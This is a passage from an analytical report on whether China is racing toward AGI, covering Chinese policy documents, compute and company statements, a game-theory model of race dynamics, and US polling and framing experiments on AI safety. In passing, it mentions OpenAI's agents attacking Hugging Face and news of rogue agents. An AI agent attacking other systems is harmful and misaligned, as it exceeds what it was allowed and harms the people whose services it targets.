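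The Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030 and has more authority, because officials' budgets and careers depend on it. AI comes up 30 times, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and the reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads the word "explore" as a sign that the leadership is not yet convinced that scaling up today's methods is the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. (Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but the same Chinese term was already in the 2017 plan.)

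On chips, basic software and machine tools, the document calls for "decisive breakthroughs" and for the state to take "extraordinary measures" to reduce its dependence on foreigners. It uses no comparable language about AGI.

### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a system built for one task. Translators at CSET prefer "general-purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, without claiming that it thinks like a human. Americans who read "AGI" in an English translation may therefore see an ambition that isn't in the original.

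The best-known case is the Politburo statement of 2023. A few months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, explained the difference between specialised and general AI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, interprets the article as clarifying that the leadership had meant something fairly ordinary. But the passage he quotes doesn't entirely support this, because the article also called general AI "strong AI" and described a system that draws inferences as people do, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

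The argument from translation has also weakened since. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI and "general-purpose large models" separately, so the two terms can hardly mean the same thing. In business, the English abbreviation has become a loose buzzword. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles". Any count of mentions of AGI in Chinese texts would have to separate these uses first. The brevity of the official references is better evidence than their wording of whether China is racing to AGI.

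### The case that AGI is central to Chinese strategy

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same documents. On this account, China's leaders don't have to choose between spreading AI and building AGI. Spreading AI brings growth and public support, which sustain frontier research, and that research keeps China independent of foreign suppliers. CSET describes a similar approach in Wuhan, where exposing AI to the city's practical problems is supposed to help produce general AI.

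Jamestown's best evidence comes from local governments. The city of Beijing and two national ministries have backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020. In 2023, the city published measures for pooling computing power and "exploring new paths" to AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan, and Shanghai issued a list of AGI subfields in April 2025. Chan replies that local officials use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and promise the same support for data, computing and applications under either name. Some of Jamestown's examples support him, such as an AGI event in Inner Mongolia that is a competition for companies with applications to show.

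The evidence from China's top leaders is weaker. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, but he did not mention AGI. Jamestown argues that the party's phrase "new generation AI" has included general intelligence since 2017, and that the AI+ Initiative's support for AI agents amounts to "applied AGI". That standard is so broad that almost any government promoting chatbots would meet it.

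Still, China's leaders have heard the idea. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed that Politburo session, thinks of AGI as a machine that does more than process data and can cope with its surroundings and with people. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the documents better than Jamestown's title or a flat denial.

### Chips, data centres and open models

Since governments can write one thing and do another, Chan also looks at what China does. He names three signs that would point to a race:

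- **Chip imports.** China would buy as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get. Instead, it has limited imports to protect its own chipmakers.
- **Central control of computing.** The state would take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It has a plan to link the country's computing centres, but this is a slow effort to use scattered capacity better.
- **Secrecy.** China would stop its companies from publishing their best models. It has encouraged them to publish.

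The second sign is the strongest evidence, because the other two also fit a country that expects a long contest. Such a country would want its own chip industry, and publishing models is a good way for whoever is behind to win users.

China has since moved a little on the third. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and gives open-source exports simpler licensing. The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. A government that expected one model to decide the balance of power would presumably want more secrecy than this. But the draft would give officials more say over which models companies can deploy abroad.

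China is also far behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, but the size of the largest sites matters a great deal for training the largest models.

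The gap could mean that China isn't trying to race or that it can't. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", covers both possibilities. The Believer blames American export controls and says that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, but spread them over many small sites that were often half idle. In a funding round for AGI, a ministry asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips and put AGI in the same category as the metaverse. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, but warned that the evidence could soon be out of date.

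The American government would not count as racing under any of these tests either. It has not taken over anyone's data centres, and it has allowed sales of H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. In the United States, it is companies that are racing, so the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project tells us little about whether China is racing until we know what Chinese companies are doing.

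### Companies that say they want AGI

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI," using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, says his company exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. In autumn 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said AI would go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. His definition rules out the looser translation of the term. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing in January 2026 where leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke.

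Some of this is salesmanship. Zhang set out his route to AGI in an interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and American executives have had similar reasons to talk about AGI. Others in the industry disagree with him, including Robin Li, who runs Baidu and has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. Zhipu's funding has also been small for a company with this goal. It had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

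A company can also want AGI without thinking that the first to build it wins everything. At the January summit, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argued that once someone shows that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. People who expect to catch up have much less reason to cut corners to be first. This expectation is perhaps the biggest difference between the two countries' AI industries, and it depends on progress being slow enough to copy.

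Many Chinese researchers also have a different kind of AI in mind. Qian finds that they often expect human-level AI to need a body, so that it can act in the physical world and learn from the results. American labs are mostly betting on software that writes better software. The Chinese route is slower and suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, so it is unclear how many researchers would still favor it if China had many more Nvidia chips.

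Qian also makes the best objection to judging China by its statements. In February 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Both look like early steps towards what American laboratories call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Neither organisation used that term, although the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". Companies automate programming because it saves money, so a country could get close to what Americans call AGI without anybody deciding to race for it.

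Chinese models are good enough to make this more than a theoretical possibility. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that seven of the 28 highest-ranked models on one index in March 2026 came from Chinese developers. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about what China intends, but an American official may care more about what it could do in a year's time.

### What outsiders cannot see

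The Chinese government might have a secret AGI programme. Chan doubts it, partly because a government with something to hide would tell its executives to stop talking about AGI. This is weak evidence, since executives in Hangzhou could keep talking for years while an army laboratory worked on something else. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he had no insight into China's defence sector.

A secret programme would still need a great deal of electricity and enormous numbers of chips, which China is short of. This makes a hidden lead unlikely, but a smaller project that builds on published models would be much harder to spot.

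The more serious difficulty is that China's intentions can change. The Five-Year Plan dates from March 2026, before the summer when Amodei says progress sped up sharply and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese leaders have seen the same news, and an official who found AGI far-fetched in 2025 may no longer think so. As late as October 2026, however, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public.

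### How Chinese media and commentators present AI

Competitive language about AI is common in China as well. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that it was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This would refute Ó hÉigeartaigh if he meant that only people linked to the United States talk about rivalry. But neither Gao's phrase nor Xi's call to "win the advantage" implies that one country will reach superintelligence and rule the rest.

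*People's Daily* has also published a much calmer article, in which China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that China uses AI to solve development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that reaching AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States and that he does not find that "epic, messianic" story in most Chinese discussion.

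Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute for general AI, treats the race as something Americans use. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he calls it "a struggle to control the narrative" even more than a technological competition. His view resembles Ó hÉigeartaigh's, but Zhu leads a state-backed effort to reach general AI by a different route, so he may object less to the race than to Americans deciding what counts as winning it.

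Even experienced readers of Chinese texts disagree about their tone. Caixin's commentary called the Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued" about AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence, in contrast to five years earlier, when there was a fear of falling behind. Both could be right if the drafters were confident about Chinese technology in general and cautious about AI.

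Systematic studies add little here because, although *The Many Morals of AI* and Parkin's summary of the DeepSeek coverage both include Chinese outlets, neither measured how often Chinese journalists describe a race to AGI.

Statements meant for foreigners are poor evidence. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses such remarks as diplomacy, and he has a point, because a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead relaxes. The plans that Chinese officials write for each other are better evidence, and AGI is nearly absent from them.

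### How a false belief could start a race

Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans come to believe it is. Rendall and colleagues warn of this, and Transformer calls the story a potential "self-fulfilling prophecy". A simple game shows how this could happen. Each government chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for the US, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

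| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

For each country, the best result is that both hold back. Racing alone is slightly worse, because a country that hurries may lose control of what it builds. The worst result is to hold back while the other races.

Let *p* be the chance, in American eyes, that China will race. The expected payoffs are then:

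- Holding back: 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*
- Racing: 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*

Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which happens once *p* exceeds one third. The threshold is below one half because the United States loses more by holding back when China races (it gets 0 instead of 2) than by racing when China holds back (it gets 3 instead of 4).

Suppose American officials first put the chance that China will race at 10%. Holding back is worth 3.6 to them and racing 2.9, so they hold back. After two years of speeches, newspaper advertisements and hearings about Chinese AGI, they raise their estimate to 50%. Nothing has changed in China, but holding back is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the United States races. Chinese officials can see that it is racing, which makes holding back worth 0 to them and racing 2, so they race too. Each country ends up with 2, when each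 could have had 4 if both had held back, and the people who predicted that China would race appear to have been right.

There are small signs of this process. Samm Sacks, the New America researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published *Winning the Race*, and one Chinese participant remarked that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. After the Five-Year Plan appeared, an article in *Study Times*, a party journal, justified China's "extraordinary measures" partly by pointing to American subsidies for chips and science. But China wanted technological independence long before that, and neither example shows that American talk has pushed China towards AGI.

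The result also depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 3.9, racing would become the better choice once *p* passed about 5%, so even a vague suspicion that China was racing would be enough. If it were 5, racing would be worth 5 − 3*p*, which is more than 4 − 4*p* for any value of *p*. The United States would then race even if it were certain that China would not. Claims that China is racing would not affect that decision, though they might affect how much money Congress provided.

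The two sides disagree about *p*, which the Chinese documents bear on, and about whether winning alone is better than both countries holding back. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence can change an American decision only if winning alone is not better. Rendall and colleagues think it is not, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Aschenbrenner expected a lead to make AI safer, since the leader could "cash in" part of it by spending more time on safety, and people who expect a decisive strategic advantage generally assume that the winner will stay in control. Someone who puts the payoff at 5 for that reason could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China and still want to race.

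## Polls that set safety against beating China

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Far fewer would go without safety rules to achieve this, although opinion divides more evenly when pollsters say that caution could mean falling behind China. The public seems to accept the rivalry described in the race frame, but not the speed and light regulation usually proposed in response.

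### How much the lead matters to Americans

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important. Another 34% chose "somewhat important", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). A politician could truthfully say that three quarters of Americans consider the lead important, or that 22% consider it extremely important.

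| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 29% |

Age divides people more than party does, with a gap of 30 points between the youngest and oldest adults and 20 between the parties. Adults under 30 are the only group here in which more people dismissed the goal than embraced it. Their concern about AI has also grown the most since 2023, and those who expect it to take their first jobs have little reason to support a race to build it faster.

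RAND had reported a more enthusiastic public a year earlier. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked whether Americans saw AI as a contest the country must win and answered with "a resounding yes", while Pew's results seem to show weaker agreement. But 37% of people in the RAND survey rated American leadership "critical", according to ArcaMax, so the majority in the title must include people who gave a milder answer.

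Wanting the United States to lead in AI also doesn't mean welcoming a contest with China. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a February and March survey that asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect seven subjects over the next ten years. Only 5% expected a positive effect on relations between the United States and China, a smaller share than for any of the other six subjects, which included household bills and mental health. 43% expected a negative effect. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect (48% compared with 38%), but very few people in either party expected AI to improve relations.

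### Which country people think is ahead

In Pew's June survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about level, and 33% were not sure. The evidence on computing power and the best models suggests that the United States is ahead. Americans may have believed years of warnings that China was about to pull ahead, or they may have been thinking of Chinese cars and phones.

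In the same survey, 43% of Democrats thought China was ahead, compared with 30% of Republicans, yet Democrats cared less about leading. Support for leading is more likely to reflect party loyalty than fear of being behind, since Trump has made dominance in AI one of his stated goals.

A poll by the London consultancy Public First, published the same month, found almost the opposite. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. (Public First has no connection with Public First Action, the political group that Anthropic funds.) Among the American respondents, 51% thought the United States was leading, 24% chose China and 25% did not know, according to Futurism.

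Part of the difference must come from Pew's "about equally advanced" option, which Public First apparently did not offer, but that option can't explain all of it. If everyone who told Pew that the countries were level had chosen the United States instead, the American share would have risen from 12% to 30%. Pew also had 8 points more unsure respondents, and adding those gives 38%, still 13 points below Public First's figure. The rest must come from the samples or the wording. Public First asked about "capability and innovation", and people may credit Americans with the innovation. Many Americans evidently have no firm idea of who is ahead.

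China did better abroad. Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries were more likely to think China was ahead in AI than the United States, while those in Japan, India and Vietnam put the United States ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11. That may be too strong, because Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as at least 40%, which could be a lead without being a majority if the other respondents were split between the United States and "don't know". In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead. Public First did not poll in China.

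People who thought China was winning did not necessarily trust it. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports that in Pew's 25-country survey of 2025, more people trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted either the United States or China, and they trusted their own governments most. Just over a third of Public First's respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media.

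### What caution costs in the question

When pollsters make Americans choose between safety and speed in AI, the results range from overwhelming support for caution to a narrow preference for being ahead of China. The results depend heavily on what respondents have to give up.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question, as Quinnipiac reports it, does not mention China.

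In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between "a careful approach" to manage AI's potential risks and "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China". This is how *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) summarises the options. In that summary, the careful option doesn't include falling behind China, so a voter could choose it and still expect to stay ahead.

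The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter rules against "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it, even with that trade-off. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unclear.

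In September 2026, Politico asked people whether it was "acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk from AI. They were split, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

In May 2024, Public First asked Americans the oldest and most demanding version of this question: whether the country should "stay at the technological frontier" by developing AI rapidly, or develop it responsibly even if this meant "letting other countries like China take the lead". *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports slightly more support for staying at the frontier.

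| Poll | What caution would cost | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Potentially the lead | Majority | Minority |
| Politico, September 2026 | Potentially falling behind | Split | Split |
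| Public First, May 2024 | The lead | 35% | 43% |

One person could answer the Fox and Public First questions differently without changing her mind. Suppose a voter ranks three outcomes, from best to worst:

1. The United States is careful and keeps the lead.
2. The United States hurries and keeps the lead.
3. The United States is careful and China takes the lead.

A voter who hopes the US can be careful and still lead would choose care in the Fox poll. She would choose the frontier in the Public First poll, because Public First tells respondents that care may let China lead. A voter who prefers safety even if China leads would choose care in both. Fox's 80% includes both kinds of voter, so it is good evidence that voters want care but poor evidence that they would accept Chinese leadership to get it.

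People gave Public First conflicting reasons for their views. One Republican man in his forties or fifties wrote, "Don't want China ahead in anything." Another, slightly older, saw China as a threat but thought the US could "deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

The dates complicate the comparison, because Public First asked its question before American views of AI became more negative in 2025 and 2026. If it asked again today, respondents might well favor caution. But Politico found opinion split in mid-September 2026, when rogue agents and human extinction were widely covered in the news, so growing unease has not produced a clear preference.

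### The other option on offer

Support for caution also depends on the alternative offered. A month after Public First's poll, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that campaigns for oversight of advanced AI, asked a similar question and got a very different answer. 75% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured a "careful controlled approach", according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. TIME, which had the results first, presented them as a rejection of the argument that the US must race China.

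But the institute's careful option meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and the alternative was to move quickly to build the most powerful systems. Someone could therefore choose caution because they feared China. In Public First's version, choosing caution meant letting China take the lead. Each wording contains an assumption about whether safety rules help or hurt against China, which politicians are still arguing about, though neither wording is dishonest.

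The institute's later polling shows how much the results depend on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters that June to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and the standards won by 78% to 8%. Few companies openly ask for no regulation, and options closer to their actual position drew almost three times as much support, though large majorities still preferred government requirements. Required government review beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards set by the government beat standards set by companies by 62% to 24%.

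About 22% of Public First's respondents chose neither side, giving answers such as "don't know", and they could have decided the result. If they had all picked responsible development, it would have won by 57% to 43%. If they had all picked the frontier, the frontier would have won by 65% to 35%. Almost nobody in the Fox poll was undecided.

None of the questions about China seems to have offered a middle option such as "set rules and try to stay ahead", although this is roughly what many politicians promise. Such an option would probably attract many people, as slowing down did when Quinnipiac offered it alongside stopping.

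### Who answered and who paid

Many of the pollsters or their sponsors wanted a particular result. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, reported that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proves advanced AI safe. It published these results in the same month as its statement against superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Policy Institute has a sister organisation that lobbies for its policies (AI Policy Institute, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 2026). Change Research works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups.

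Industry sponsors ask different questions. In December 2024, the industry group TechNet and the pollster Morning Consult found that three in five adults expected AI to help the United States compete with other countries, Axios (2024) reported. People can expect this and still want strict rules. Sponsors can influence poll results by choosing the questions, so they rarely need to falsify anything.

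America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support rose by 14 points to 33%. The group presents this as a shift in opinion. The shift is large, but two thirds of respondents still did not choose speed after hearing the argument. Asking the same people twice also encourages them to change their answers in response to the hint. A better test would be to give the argument to a random half of the sample.

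The polls also recruit people differently. The AI Policy Institute uses volunteers from online panels, and its June 2026 survey found that concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 64. Pew, which samples at random, found in the same month that adults under 30 were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Differences in the questions and age bands may explain some of this, as may the institute's decision to poll only likely voters. But volunteer polls can be badly wrong about young adults, as the Holocaust question showed, so the institute's overall majorities deserve more trust than its breakdown by age.

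### Wanting the lead and the safeguards

The Fox poll is the best check on the sponsored polls. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran it together using a random sample from the voter rolls, and Fox's audience leans towards the party that talks most about beating China. The poll favoured caution as strongly as almost any the safety groups have published, so those groups did not invent the preference for caution.

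AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked people to rate each goal separately instead of choosing between them. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten called human control and protecting workers extremely or very important, about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. If the figure for China was around 45%, at least a quarter of adults must have rated both human control and competition with China that highly, and the true overlap is probably larger.

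A March 2025 Change Research poll found that a majority of voters wanted stricter AI rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and that a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Some voters must have held both views. The two can be consistent, since export controls could slow China while safety rules applied at home. Anthropic's position is close to this.

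Democrats and Republicans differ mainly over competition. Labow notes that similar shares of each party prioritized human control, workers and innovation, but they differed more on competing with other countries and on the environment. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The widest gap was over export controls on AI, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

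In Politico's poll, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Fewer in each group agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause: 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters, according to Landymore. Trump voters were also more likely to want to keep building powerful AI for its benefits (40%, compared with 28% of Harris voters). Across the whole sample, 63% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity and 48% supported a pause, so at least 15% of adults saw that risk but did not support a pause.

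Distrust of China may explain some of that reluctance. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Someone who would accept a slowdown that bound both countries could still reject one that she expected only Americans to observe. None of the trade-off questions distinguished between these two kinds of slowdown, although Coxon proposed a joint one on television that September.

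## Experiments on what frames do to opinion

Short texts about AI can change what people say about it, usually slightly. Headlines about extinction make readers somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but there is no consistent evidence that these headlines make readers less worried about present harms. There is much less experimental evidence on the effects of the race with China argument, even though politicians rely on it heavily.

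Polls and counts of news stories cannot show whether a message changed anyone's mind. People who read frightening stories about AI may be worried because of the stories, or read them because they were already worried. RAND had a similar problem when it tried to explain why Americans wanted their country to lead in AI. People who said they knew more about AI also cared more about leading, and RAND inferred that many of them wanted to seize the technology's opportunities. But enthusiasm for AI might make people both learn about it and want their country to lead, without the learning causing the wish to lead.

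Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different stories. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and give half the Northgate story about a system that nobody can reliably stop, and the other half the story about America being back in front. The two groups should contain about the same number of worriers, Republicans and bookkeepers. If 60% of the first group then want a pause in AI development and 50% of the second do, the stories probably caused the difference, because chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

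### Extinction headlines and present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Gebru and her co-authors made a version of this argument in reply to the pause letter. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* also made a version of it, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

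If the argument holds for individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

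Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in 100 participants raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs.

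The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
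| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look true by chance even if all were false.

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it, although that experiment had no British participants and asked people to rate several statements about each kind of risk instead of one. Judging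 from the published figures, the third result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If extinction headlines distract individual readers in this way, the effect is probably small.

### What the distraction argument can still claim

Some people thought the result settled the question. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* states that Hoes had checked the claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" making people less alert to present problems.

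The ratings provide little evidence about how readily present harms come to mind unprompted, because the questionnaire asked participants to think about them. If a month of extinction stories kept someone from thinking about biased hiring software, these ratings would not show it.

Defenders of the argument can also say that individual readers were never their main concern. A person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented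 harms less visible.

This institutional version has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and examines whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. One supposed effect is more hype and investment, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and faster development then made people more worried about existential risk. According to the paper, technology executives could still draw attention away from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

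Two facts mentioned earlier also count against the idea that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns about AI. Existential risk was rare in the articles that Allaham and colleagues counted, and even after Coxon's warning, the AI measure with the best chance in Congress concerned electricity bills. Neither fact settles the question, because nobody knows what editors and senators would have done without the warnings, and researchers can't run an experiment to find out, as they can when they randomly assign headlines to readers.

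### Messages about the race with China

Abiri writes that fear of falling behind has become "a powerful political argument against AI regulation". He bases this on what politicians say. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, for example, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Such statements show that politicians find the argument useful, but they could be wrong about its effect on voters.

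In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe ran an early test, surveying 2,000 American adults through YouGov for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all respondents that, according to leading analysts, a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Three of the four groups then read a short news article. One article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official. Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who also spoke of creating AI "for the good of the world".

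Everyone then answered two questions. The first was whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Article | People | For more military AI | Against more military AI | For cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
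| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Danger of war, with Musk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Danger of war, with Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The only clear effect was that the article quoting Musk reduced support for military AI. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% decrease in agreement, but the share in favour fell by only 3 percentage points. The 27% seems to refer to the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Judging from the published percentages, that average was about 0.54 without an article and 0.38 with the one quoting Musk. The percentage drop is large because the starting average was low.

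The call to stay ahead of China did not increase support for military AI, but the race frame may still have an effect. Even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning, so there was no group without the race frame for comparison. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a true shift of 4 or 5 points. The effect of the Musk article is uncertain too, because a similar warning with a quotation from Hawking changed almost nothing. Hawking's more hopeful words may have softened the message, or the Musk result may be due to chance.

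Zhang and Dafoe's more durable finding is that people did not treat more military AI and cooperation with China as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. The trade-off polls of 2025 and 2026 similarly suggest that many Americans want both the lead and the safeguards.

In a later experiment, described in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) makes the compatible argument that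 the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support domestic AI.

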